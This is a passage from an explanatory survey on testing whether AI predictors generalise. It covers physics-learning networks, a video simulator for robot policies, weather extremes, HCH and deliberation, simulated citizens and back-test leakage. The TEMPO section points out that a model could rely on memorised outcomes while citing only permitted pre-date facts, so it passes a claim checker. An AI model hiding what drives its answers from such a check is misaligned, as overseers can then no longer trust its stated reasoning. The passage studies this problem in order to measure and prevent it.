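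The data may explain part of the failure. The force depends on the planet's mass, *m*₁, but a planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, so *m*₁ is hard to infer from orbits. But this would not explain why the implied formula changed from one sample to the next, or why some versions did not depend on distance.

Experiments by Vafa and colleagues with the board game Othello suggest that such networks learn little more than they need to choose a legal move, rather than the mechanism itself. In Othello, players take turns placing pieces, and the board determines which moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves, and the networks' preferred next move was legal about 90% of the time. When further trained to reconstruct the board, the networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the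 real one. Networks that relied more on the true state of the board also did better when trained on new questions about it, such as which player had more pieces.

The unseen solar systems were a random test set from the same simulator, with the same range of orbits, so excellent accuracy on them did not show that the network could predict forces. A different network design may help, since Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravitation from orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates how a transformer's built-in tendencies affect whether it learns the physics.

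### Testing robots in generated video

Simulators let a developer observe situations that would be slow or dangerous to set up, but a simulator is itself a predictive model that needs checking. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) checks one against more than 1,600 real trials. A Google DeepMind team adapted Veo 2, a video-generating model, to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show as the robot moved. The program that controls a robot, called a *policy*, turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The team connected a policy to the video model so they could watch the policy attempt a task without using the robot.

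The first evaluation used familiar conditions, with eight versions of a policy and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Human raters marked each eight-second video as a success or failure. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated how often they succeeded.

They then tested unfamiliar conditions. An image-editing model changed the first frame, and the team built matching scenes with real objects. The changes were:

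- a coloured cloth in the background
- a small soft toy the policy had never seen
- a large soft toy, about 10 to 12 inches long
- an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, such as a toy jeep or a teacup

For the best policy, the simulator predicted that extra toys would matter least, a new background more, and a new object to handle most. The real trials largely matched these predictions, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. The largest real difference in success rate that the simulator ranked in the wrong order averaged 6 percentage points. The simulator also compared different policies well when the background or the extra toys changed. Its comparisons were harder to judge with new objects, because every policy did badly.

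The predicted success rates were again too low. A developer can use such a simulator to choose between policies, but not to show that one succeeds often enough to deploy. Objects also sometimes appeared from nowhere in the simulation while the robot was handling something else, and contact between the robot and small objects was simulated poorly.

The policies had never trained on these toys, but the video model had probably seen many soft toys and coloured cloths in the very large collection of videos it learned from before the team adapted it. The trials are therefore good evidence about using a broadly trained simulator to test a narrowly trained policy, but weaker evidence about how the simulator would handle something absent from its own training data.

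The team also searched for dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors lying on the keyboard. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. This confirms that the simulator can correctly predict dangerous behaviour. To estimate how many dangers it misses, the team would also need real trials of scenes in which it predicted no problem, ideally drawn at random.

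### Events that no vehicle has recorded

Developers of self-driving cars have an even stronger reason to use simulators, because they cannot stage serious accidents on public roads. Choromanski and colleagues cite GAIA-3, a model that the driving company Wayve announced in 2025, as a related example of using edited scenes to evaluate safety. A developer could take an ordinary recording, add a child running out from behind a bus, and see what the driving system does.

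A video can look convincing and still get the physics wrong. A car braking from speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2μ*g*), where μ is the coefficient of friction and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 kilometres per hour, that is about 14 metres on dry road, where μ is around 0.7, and about 98 metres on ice, where it may be 0.1. A simulator trained mostly on dry roads might generate realistic-looking ice on which the car stops after 30 metres, and the driving system would then pass a test it should fail.

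Holding out a whole range of conditions can reveal such errors. Suppose a company has recordings of emergency braking on dry roads and in heavy rain, but none on ice. It could train a version of the simulator without the rain recordings, use it to generate braking in rain, and compare the stopping distances with those in the recordings. If the simulator gets rain wrong, there is little reason to trust it on ice. Accurate results in rain would be encouraging, but ice reduces friction far more than rain does. The formula connects the two conditions and shows how much further ice is from dry roads.

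Weather researchers have begun to generate unrecorded events too. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start from a real storm and use a weather model to find small changes in the initial conditions that would have made it far more destructive. They altered Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, so that it turned west like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the American East Coast in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They suggest using such storms for emergency planning and as training data.

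Whether the altered Fiona is realistic depends on the weather model that produced it. If a model behaved like the FourCastNet copies trained without strong storms, it would be a poor guide to what an extreme storm could do. Generated events also don't show how often real ones will happen. An insurer or safety regulator needs to know both how often an event will happen and what its consequences would be, and Sun and colleagues warn that AI climate models may not reliably estimate the frequency of extremes beyond their training data.

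### How to choose the gap

Passing a held-out test is most informative when the held-out regime is at least as far from the training data as the conditions the model will eventually have to predict. The developer has to measure that distance by how much the underlying mechanism differs. Central pressure alone and geographic distance were both poor measures for FourCastNet, because training on low pressures outside the tropics did not help it predict the held-out storms, while training on storms in a different ocean did.

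A single cutoff also gives only one measurement of how errors grow outside the training range. A developer could train separate models with cutoffs at 1,000, 988 and 980 hPa and compare how quickly the errors grow beyond each one. If the errors grow slowly and in the same way each time, the developer has some basis for estimating the error in conditions slightly beyond the record.

The developer also has to choose the regime before seeing any results. Suppose a useless model has a 10% chance of passing any one test by luck. If researchers try ten independent regimes, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so reporting only that pass would be misleading. Revising a model until it passes gradually creates the same problem, because the held-out regime has then influenced the model. Climate projections are strong in this respect because researchers published them before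 the outcomes existed. The Mexican study is weaker because, although Todd and Wolpin did not fit their model to data from the programme, other researchers had already studied its effects, and a reader has to trust that this knowledge did not influence the model's design.

Withholding a regime properly can take a lot of computation. Sun and colleagues could not adapt an existing FourCastNet, because it had already learned from strong storms. They trained 25 models from scratch, each taking about seven days on four graphics processors, or about 700 processor-days in total. FourCastNet needs little computation by current standards, and a large language model would need far more. Removing a regime from the language model's training data would also be harder, since people may have described it in many unrelated documents.

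The hardest assumption to check is that the same mechanism operates on both sides of the gap. Tropical cyclones in the Atlantic and the Pacific obey the same physics, and a Mexican family weighs school against wages both before and after a subsidy. But an intervention can change the mechanism, as the irrigation project did in the Malaysian village. A held-out test can only use conditions already recorded, so it cannot detect a mechanism that appears only outside them.

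## Predicting idealised human judgment

Nobody can observe what a person would conclude with far more time, knowledge or help than anyone has had. Researchers can instead test whether a model that predicts people's quick judgments also predicts their judgments after an hour or a week of thought. They still need to define the idealised judgment, so that it is clear what the slower judgments are supposed to approach.

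### Christiano's definition of considered judgment

"What she would conclude after a thousand years" is vague because it doesn't specify what she reads, whom she talks to or how she stays sane. In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano replaces the thousand years with a few days of work and access to an oracle. The person receives a question and may reason, write programs, run experiments or consult a friend. They may also ask the oracle any other question, and it immediately returns their own *considered judgment* on it. That judgment is the answer they would have given if they had started with that other question and had the same few days and the same oracle.

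Christiano later called the scheme HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody in it thinks for more than a few days, but people can build on each other's work. In his chess example, a person who wants to know whether White can win from some position asks the oracle about each position White could move to. The people answering those questions ask about the positions one move later, and so on until someone sees a checkmate and reports it. Correct answers then pass back, move by move, to the first person.

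In symbols, let *J* be the oracle and let *R*ᴶ(*Q*) be the person's answer to question *Q* when they can consult *J*. The oracle gives the person's considered judgment if

*J*(*Q*) = *R*ᴶ(*Q*) for every question *Q*.

Christiano notes that at least one such *J* always exists if it can answer at random. Suppose the person answers question A with the opposite of the oracle's answer to B, and answers B with the oracle's answer to A. No fixed yes-or-no answers satisfy both rules. But if *a* and *b* are the probabilities of answering yes to A and B, the rules become *a* = 1 − *b* and *b* = *a*, which hold when both probabilities are one half.

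There may also be many solutions. If the person copies the oracle's answer to B when asked A, and its answer to A when asked B, the only condition is *a* = *b*, and any shared probability satisfies it. This could happen in the chess example if the person forgot that a game can return to an earlier position. Worse, an answer could be so manipulative that anyone who reads it repeats it as their own answer to whatever they were asked. Christiano thinks this unlikely, because people can answer some questions directly and can check their own reasoning in enormous detail. If that were not enough, he would allow only sets of questions that cannot lead back to themselves.

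Because the solution is not unique, an audit of the scheme can pass even when the answers are wrong. Christiano would use a predictor as the oracle and have the real person answer about 1% of the questions, chosen at random, consulting the predictor along the way. This tests whether *J*(*Q*) equals *R*ᴶ(*Q*), which is true of every solution, including one that wrongly answers yes to both A and B.

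The audited questions also have to resemble the ones people will ask. Christiano therefore has the predictor generate them, by predicting which questions will come up. He rejects random computer files as questions because nearly all of them would be gibberish, so a predictor could be right on 99.999% of them and wrong on every question that makes sense.

### Running shorter versions

Nobody can run HCH in full, but a research team could run its first few levels. At level 0, a person answers alone. At level 1, the person can consult people at level 0, and so on. If everyone above level 0 asks ten questions, one answer takes the work of 11 people at level 1, 111 at level 2, 1,111 at level 3 and about 11 billion at level 10.

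A team could train a model on levels 0 and 1, have it predict the answers at level 2, and then pay for enough level 2 answers to check the predictions. It could also train on judgments made within ten minutes and test on judgments that took a day. In both cases, the longer process is a held-out regime. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, from the research organisation Ought, connects extra help with extra thinking time. Ought planned to train fast systems to predict the judgments of people with more and more help, and expected the early stages to resemble predicting what one person would say after thinking longer.

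The range researchers can test, from a minute to a day, is short compared with the extrapolation from a day to a thousand years. A day is 1,440 times as long as a minute, or a little over three tenfold increases. A thousand years is about 365,000 times as long as a day, or about five and a half tenfold increases.

The check also tests only how well the model predicts the process, which may itself produce poor judgments. Christiano considers the objection that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would be no better than the child's first reaction. A model could predict that judgment perfectly, however long the child deliberated, and the answer would still be worthless. He hopes that adults differ in kind, because they know to ask how to approach a question and have time to use the reply. If an adult's answers kept improving with more time or help, that would be some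 evidence for this, at least on questions where someone can recognise improvement.

### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried the simplest version of the check. They collected about 25,000 probability judgments from more than 800 people on two tasks. In the Fermi task, people judged, without looking anything up, whether one quantity was smaller than another (for example, whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg). In the Politifact task, they judged whether a politician's or journalist's statement was true, and could search the web.

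Each person answered the same question three times. For Fermi questions, they had 15 seconds for the first answer, up to 60 more for the second, and up to another 180 for the third. The limits for Politifact were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, so no judgment took more than eight minutes.

The researchers then trained several algorithms to predict people's third, slow answers. In one version they removed 97% of the slow answers from the training data, to imitate a project that could collect only a few. The table gives the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual slow answers, so lower is better.

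| Method | Fermi, full data | Fermi, few slow answers | Politifact, full data | Politifact, few slow answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Neural network using the identity of person and question | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Predict the true answer with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
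| Predict the typical answer, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

A method that always predicted the correct answer with full confidence did much worse at predicting people's judgments than one that always predicted 50%, because people were still unsure after several minutes. An algorithm with more information than the person also has to model what the person doesn't know.

The regression lost little accuracy when most of the slow answers were missing, but Evans and colleagues found that fast and slow judgments were more alike than they had hoped, which made the task easier. They could not distinguish real differences between people from noise, and each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for their algorithms to learn from the wording. The regression did not use the wording, so it could not have predicted answers to a question nobody had yet answered. Some slow answers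 always remained in the training data, so no algorithm had to extrapolate to a length of time absent from its training data. The team concluded that the dataset was unsuitable for testing such predictions and published it mainly so that others could avoid their mistakes.

### Simulated citizens and real deliberation

A *deliberative poll* is a longer process whose result is recorded. Organisers survey a group of citizens, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and survey them again. In 2017, South Korea held one on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, and the final session lasted three days.

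In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce it with six language models, including GPT-6-sol. For each model they created 498 simulated citizens, using the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real survey respondents. The simulated citizens read short summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table shows support for resuming construction among those who took a side.

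| Stage | Real panel | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 29% to 89% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34% to 63% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 31% to 49% |

A prediction that the discussion would change nothing would have been wrong by 0.1 percentage points. The simulated debates shifted support by up to 18 points, and every model ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real result.

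Little of the change came from the simulated citizens listening to one another. When Jang and colleagues let each one see only its own earlier contributions, the final shares were within 9 percentage points of those from the debates. In a separate test, they gave each citizen an argument against its position. When they labelled the argument as the citizen's own previous statement, 81% to 93% changed sides. In every model, fewer changed sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it was unlabelled. Reading the transcripts would not have revealed this. When AI judges scored debates on other policy questions, groups in which nobody changed sides did at least as well on most measures of good discussion as groups in which many did.

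A second comparison used America in One Room, a 2019 event that brought together 526 registered voters. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) gave simulated versions of those voters balanced policy briefings and measured how their answers changed. The most striking results came from five questions about supporters of the opposing party, answered on a scale from 0 to 10, where a positive change means more hostility.

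| | Average change |
|---|---|
| Real voters | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles about subjects such as pasta and chess. The voters simulated by GPT-5.1 and Gemini, the two models tested this way, then became 0.75 points less hostile. Irrelevant reading changed them more than three times as much as the real event changed the real voters. Even a model that correctly predicted the human change would need this kind of control before anyone credited it with predicting the effect of information.

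These are poor results for processes lasting a few days, but neither study tested the best prediction a model could make. Jang and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, described each person by five facts, and had no equivalent of the expert question sessions. Wali and Tayyab's main test gave the models only the briefings, whereas the real voters also deliberated together. Both studies asked models to play individuals, while the economics forecasts that Vivalt tested came from asking models directly for the average result, which may work better here too. When asked directly, all six models in the Korean study correctly identified the panel's real recommendation, probably because they had read about it, but their simulated citizens still reached the opposite result.

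Developers may use such simulations before anyone has validated them. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes a method for changing a model's preferences using a simulated citizens' assembly. Simulated citizens with profiles drawn from census data each vote between two outcomes, and their vote shares become the training target. If simulated votes differ from real ones as much as they did in Korea, training would move the model towards preferences that no actual assembly holds.

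### Errors that accumulate over many rounds

A predictor can do well on each step of a long deliberation and still get its outcome wrong. Yudkowsky (2015) imagined an important remark that a person is unlikely to make in any single round but would make at least once in 100. A model that always outputs the most likely reply would never make that remark, and it would miss an overseer's rare objections for the same reason.

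If the person makes it with probability 1% in each round, independently of the others, the chance that they make it at least once in 100 rounds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The obvious remedy is to sample from the predicted distribution, as Christiano's predictor does, instead of returning the most likely answer. If the predictor gives the remark a 1% chance each round, it too has a 63% chance of making it at least once.

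That is enough if the rounds are independent. But if the person is certain to raise the point exactly once in 100 rounds, at an unpredictable moment, the chance in any round is still 1% averaged over all deliberations, but it rises to 1 in 50 for the next round after 50 rounds of silence, and to certainty after 99. A predictor that ignores the history and samples at 1% in every round will omit the remark in 37% of deliberations, though the person would never omit it. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that a good predictor would anticipate the remark by the hundredth round. He answered that a system with incomplete knowledge of people might well miss it, and that there may be no final round, only a gradual decline over a million of them.

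Sampling also requires accurate small probabilities, which are hard to check. If the true chance of the remark is 1% per round and the model puts it at 0.1%, the chance of hearing it at least once in 100 independent rounds falls from 63% to about 10%. But the expected Brier score per round rises only from 0.0099 to 0.00998, because the penalty for the mistake is (0.001 − 0.01)², or 0.000081. An audit that scored single rounds would therefore be unlikely to detect the mistake. Auditing the hundredth round is also difficult, because a real person brought in at that point has not lived through the 99 simulated rounds and may react differently from someone who had.

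Sampling also cannot produce a reply to which the model gives no probability. In Yudkowsky's analogy, a person can look into ten barrels that an AI system cannot see into. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The system predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white balls. The prediction is reasonable given the data, but the person can plainly see that it is wrong. Yudkowsky thought that a person's earlier judgments would likewise not reveal the answers to some philosophical questions.

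Faithful sampling reproduces people's rare mistakes as well as their rare insights. If an HCH answer depends on 1,000 sub-answers and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, all of them are right only 37% of the time. Christiano compares the problem to computing with unreliable parts, where correction helps only if it removes more errors than it adds. Taking the majority of three independent answers would reduce the error rate to about 3 in a million, and all 1,000 sub-answers would then be right 99.7% of the time. But three samples from one model don't have independent errors, because if the model wrongly gives "red" a high probability, all three samples will probably be "red".

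### When idealisations disagree

Different ways of improving a person's judgment can lead to different conclusions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) had people discuss policy questions with language models and compared their changes of opinion with those in earlier deliberative polls. On average, the two kinds of discussion shifted opinion similarly. On the questions from America in One Room, however, talking to a model moved people's opinions further apart, increasing the standard deviation by 0.11, while talking to other citizens in the original poll had reduced it by 0.13. It isn't obvious which set of opinions is more considered.

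The same could happen with stronger idealisations. An ethics committee might decide to ban experiments on animals after a thousand years of discussion, but allow them if its members answered through HCH, where nobody considers the question for more than a few days. Someone who believes in a single right answer would conclude that at least one process had gone wrong, just as if two methods of analysing a chess position disagreed. Someone who doubts that there is one would reply that the rules of chess settle which analysis is right, whereas choosing between these processes is itself a moral choice. Asking the committee to choose may not help, because each process might lead it to choose that same process.

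*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* says it is debatable whether any actions are good in such an idealised sense, and points out that developers cannot yet train AI on that sense of good. Christiano also says it is far from clear what the right answer to a question is, and he would settle for a very good one. Even if adults turn out to be like the four-year-old, he expects their considered judgment to be much wiser than their present views.

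A prediction about one fully specified process can be correct however this argument is resolved, but a developer who acts on the prediction must defend the choice of process. Short experiments could show how much that choice matters. Researchers could randomly assign similar groups to a day of private study, a day of discussion, or a day with level 0 helpers, then repeat the experiment over a week and a month. If the groups' conclusions converged as the time increased, the choice of process would matter less, but if they diverged, a developer should report a separate prediction for each process.

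## Back-testing forecasts on past events

In a back-test, a model forecasts past events as if from an earlier date. The outcomes are already known, so developers can check the forecasts immediately. Forecasts about 2040 can eventually be checked too, unlike predictions about a thousand years of deliberation, but few developers can wait until 2040 to learn whether a model forecasts well.

Information about an outcome may reach the model that is supposed to predict it, which is called *leakage*. A back-test with leakage partly measures memory, and the score doesn't show how much.

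### How the answer gets in

A model can most obviously get the answer to a past question from its training text. A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which no text entered its training data. A model with a cutoff of December 2025 may already have learned who won an election in 2024. Researchers therefore prefer questions that *resolved*, meaning their answers became known, after the cutoff.

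Published training cutoffs are approximate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers publish them to warn users about out-of-date answers, and that the true cutoff may be a few months later. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o, and the model denied knowing about later events. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. It may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. The paper recommends leaving a gap of a few months between the stated cutoff and the events used for testing.

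Many forecasting systems also search the web, and a date filter does not reliably keep out later pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and restricted the results to January to September 2024. One result, dated 14 January, highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee did not announce until October.

Even a search that returns only old pages can reveal information about later events, because today's search engine ranks those pages. A search for "wuhan" restricted to before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6" restricted to before 2020 returned pages about American politics, although the attack on the US Capitol took place in 2021.

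Leakage through search may have affected a well-known result. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, on 177 past questions, a language model system had a Brier score of 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952. The system's lead depended on a final rescaling of its probabilities that was not applied to the crowd's. Without the rescaling, the system scored 0.0999. An informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed, and the review describes it as plausible that wrongly dated search results had helped the system.

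The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. For example, a back-test run in 2025 might include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. The answer is known because she died in 2022, but a "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. A model given the date of the back-test can therefore deduce that the answer is "no" without any information about her health.

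Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, had a similar flaw. Questions that researchers write from later news reports can be worse, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. In one such set, simple classifiers could answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would think to ask beforehand. Researchers can avoid the first flaw by keeping only questions for which they could have confirmed every possible answer by the test date.

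### Why the usual check fails

To look for leakage, researchers usually compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, they conclude that it remembered some of the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) argues that this comparison cannot support that conclusion.

A back-test score combines skill, recency and leakage. The researcher wants to measure skill. Recency is the legitimate advantage a model has on questions close to the cutoff. A model trained on a lot of text about the weeks before an event will forecast that event better than an event a year later, when its training data is out of date. Recency and leakage both tend to make a model look better on earlier questions, so a higher score on those questions could come from either.

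Zhang and Stadie demonstrated this with five leading models and questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test. They kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff, so the model could not have memorised the answers. They split each model's questions by date into an earlier and a later half and measured how much the model improved on the human crowd's Brier score in each half.

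Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 Brier points. An auditor would have flagged all four for leakage. When Zhang and Stadie tested all five models on the same period, March to July 2026, the differences shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was statistically significant. GPT-5.5's difference fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The original differences were therefore due more to the periods than to the models. Besides recency, changes in the questions over time may have contributed, but neither is leakage.

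Collecting more questions would not solve the problem. Let *m* be a model's average Brier score on events before its cutoff, and let *m*₀ be the score it would have earned using only legitimate information. The amount by which leakage flatters the model is

*B* = *m*₀ − *m*.

The back-test reveals *m* but not *m*₀. Zhang and Stadie assume only that leakage never makes the average score worse and that it stops at the cutoff. The honest score *m*₀ could then be anything from *m* up to 1, the worst possible Brier score, so

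0 ≤ *B* ≤ 1 − *m*.

Every value in this interval provably fits the data equally well. Asking a million more questions would measure *m* more precisely but would not narrow the interval.

If a model has a Brier score of 0.15, leakage could have lowered that score by anything from 0 to 0.85. If we assume that its forecasts without leakage would be no worse on average than saying 50% every time, which scores 0.25, the upper limit falls to 0.10. That range still includes both no leakage and a model with no forecasting skill. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage, because it could have offset harder questions in the earlier period.

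### What half a memory is worth

A model may have read only hints of an outcome, such as a report that one candidate was ahead on election night. Zhang and Stadie describe this with a simple formula. If *h* is the honest forecast, *Y* is the outcome (1 or 0) and *w* is the strength of the leakage, the model states

*P* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wY*.

Leakage of strength *w* moves the forecast that fraction of the way to the right answer. The remaining error is 1 − *w* times the honest error, so the Brier score is (1 − *w*)² times the honest score *b*₀. The improvement is therefore

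*b*₀ − (1 − *w*)²*b*₀ = *b*₀*w*(2 − *w*).

Suppose the honest forecast for an event that happened is 0.6.

| Strength of leakage, *w* | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.160 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.078 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

Under squared-error scoring, leaked information that moves a forecast halfway to the actual outcome cuts the error score by three quarters. Leakage can therefore badly distort a back-test even if the model never recalls an outcome outright.

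Leakage also distorts scores most on surprising events. If the forecast without leakage for an event that happened is 0.1, leakage of strength 0.5 improves the score by 0.61. If that forecast is 0.9, the improvement is less than 0.01. A few remembered surprises can therefore affect a model's score more than many remembered events that were easy to predict, so the percentage of questions that the model has seen is a poor measure of the error in its score. The formula assumes that leaked information always points towards the truth, but an early news report can be mistaken.

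### Two ways to measure leakage

Since the scores alone cannot reveal *B*, researchers need some outside reference. Zhang and Stadie propose two.

The training cutoff offers one way to measure leakage. Without leakage, a model's accuracy should change gradually from one week to the next. Leakage should stop at the cutoff, so if scores are clearly worse for questions that resolved just after it than for those that resolved just before, the size of the drop measures the leakage there. Economists call this method a *regression discontinuity*. It requires that the documented cutoff is right and that nothing else about the questions changes abruptly on that date. It also measures leakage only near the cutoff. To estimate leakage for events two years earlier, a researcher would have to guess how accurate the model would have been on them without it.

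A small jump at the cutoff is weak evidence of a clean test. The change there is less sharp because news takes time to enter training data and people often know how an event will end weeks before it formally resolves.

The other reference is a second model whose cutoff is earlier than every question in the test. It cannot have memorised any of the answers, so leakage cannot explain a change in its score between the two periods. Suppose, with invented numbers where lower is better, that the tested model scores 0.12 on questions before its cutoff and 0.18 on those after it, while the second model scores 0.17 and 0.20. The second model's score worsened by 0.03. If the tested model's score would have worsened by the same amount without leakage, the other 0.03 of its 0.06 change is due to leakage, and its corrected score for the earlier questions is 0.15.

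Recency must affect the two models equally, even if one forecasts better than the other. This is hard to guarantee because a weak model may forecast so poorly that being close to its cutoff barely helps it. The calculation then counts the stronger model's benefit from recency as leakage. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used the old GPT-3.5-Turbo for comparison, their leakage estimate for one model rose to 0.055. With a better-matched comparison model, GPT-5, they found no significant leakage.

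### Testing the method on planted leakage

To test the jump method, Zhang and Stadie created leakage of a known size. They continued training two copies of an open model on the same 95 million tokens of text, mixed with invented news stories about 988 forecasting questions. One copy's stories stated the outcomes, while the other copy was trained on the same stories with the outcomes removed, so it gained recent knowledge but no answers. They randomly varied the number of stories per question from 0 to 64.

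The copy that had read outcomes gained nothing on questions with no stories, about 0.01 Brier points on questions with one story, and 0.063 on questions with 64. The gain was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest. The formula *b*₀*w*(2 − *w*) predicted the gain within its margin of error in 7 of 10 groups. It considerably overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of what it had read.

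The copy with planted outcomes showed a jump of 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, compared with 0.012 in the clean copy, so the method had found the leakage in the right place. But the average gain per question was 0.024, less than half the size of the jump.

Much of the excess arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the copy exposed to them more likely to answer "no" to everything. This bias had little effect on its scores before the cutoff, where most answers were "no" anyway, but it made the later forecasts worse. A jump at the cutoff therefore reflects the total effect of contamination, including damage to the later scores, so simply subtracting it from the earlier scores can overcorrect them.

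Zhang and Stadie then tested models whose leakage nobody knew.

| Test | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jump at the cutoff, compared with other companies' models | DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | No significant jump |
| Jump at the cutoff, compared with forecasts archived before the outcomes | GPT-5.5 | 0.078 |
| Clean comparison model, GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-35B and four others | No significant leakage |
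| Jump in the share of coding problems solved | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.090 and 0.095 |

The coding result supports the method, because other evidence had already shown contamination in that test and each model's score changed significantly only at its own cutoff. The finding about GPT-5.5 is less secure. Only 60 of its 399 questions resolved before the cutoff, and the comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller jump of 0.034, which could have been due to chance. Zhang and Stadie describe the finding as a sign of leakage around December 2025, not an accusation. It is fair evidence that some leakage occurred, but not a reliable measure of how much.

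The negative results are also inconclusive. The smallest leakage the tests could reliably detect was about 0.05 to 0.11 Brier points, depending on the model, so they could easily have missed smaller amounts.

### Restricting what a model may use

Instead of correcting a score afterwards, a researcher can try to stop the model from using later information. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, do this with a system called TimeSPEC. It works in five steps:

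1. The model searches for evidence with a date filter and drafts a forecast with reasons.
2. A checker splits the reasons into separate claims and looks up when each became public.
3. If any claim is too recent, the model searches again for older evidence and writes a new draft.
4. The checker examines the new draft in the same way.
5. The model makes a final forecast from a prompt containing only the question and the approved claims.

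One study measured leakage as the share of a forecast's reasoning that came from information after the forecast date, giving more weight to claims that moved the forecast further. When Qwen3.5-35B was told to ignore events after that date, its leakage rate was 5.2%. Adding date-filtered search improved its Brier score from 0.195 to 0.146 but raised leakage to 13.1%. TimeSPEC reduced leakage to 1.8%, with a Brier score of 0.161. Across the study's three models, leakage with TimeSPEC ranged from 0.8% to 1.8%.

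Date filters work badly. On questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, date-filtered search still produced leakage of 17% to 19%. All of this leakage must have come from the search results, because no outcome could have come from memory.

*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) trains the model itself to cite only evidence from before a given date. The model writes several answers to each question. If any of them contains a claim from after the date, each answer gets a reward of exp(−0.5*n*), where *n* is the number of such claims in that answer. An answer with none gets a reward of 1 and an answer with one gets 0.61, regardless of accuracy. The training rewards accurate forecasts only when none of the answers contains such a claim.

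The table compares the methods for Qwen3.5-35B on three tasks: ranking companies by future stock returns, predicting basketball players' salaries, and predicting court case outcomes. Each cell gives the share of claims that leaked, then the accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Stocks | Salaries | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore later events | 12.7%, 0.690 | 11.9%, 0.558 | 2.1%, 0.675 |
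| Date-filtered search | 6.8%, 0.603 | 3.7%, 0.778 | 4.0%, 0.890 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.5%, 0.590 | 0.7%, 0.656 | 0.8%, 0.811 |
| TEMPO | 2.4%, 0.630 | 1.7%, 0.631 | 0.6%, 0.741 |
| Instruction only, on events after the cutoff | 0.2%, 0.497 | 0.4%, 0.549 | 0.0%, 0.647 |

Both methods clearly reduce the number of claims from after the date, but they may not remove the influence of the outcome, because they check only what a model writes, not what it learned in training. A model whose training data showed which company did best could favour that company while citing only facts from before the date, and every claim would pass. TEMPO could encourage this, since it rewards accuracy on events whose outcomes may be in the training data.

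The stock results give some reason for concern. A score of 0.5 means no relation between the predicted and actual rankings, and the model scored 0.497 on events it could not have read about. After TEMPO training, it scored 0.630 on past events. Zhang and Stadie take the difference as evidence of genuine prediction. They may be right, since the training could have improved the model, and the past events, which came from the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, may have been easier to predict. But hidden memory would produce the same difference. Testing the trained model on events after its cutoff would help separate these explanations.

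### Replaying an archive

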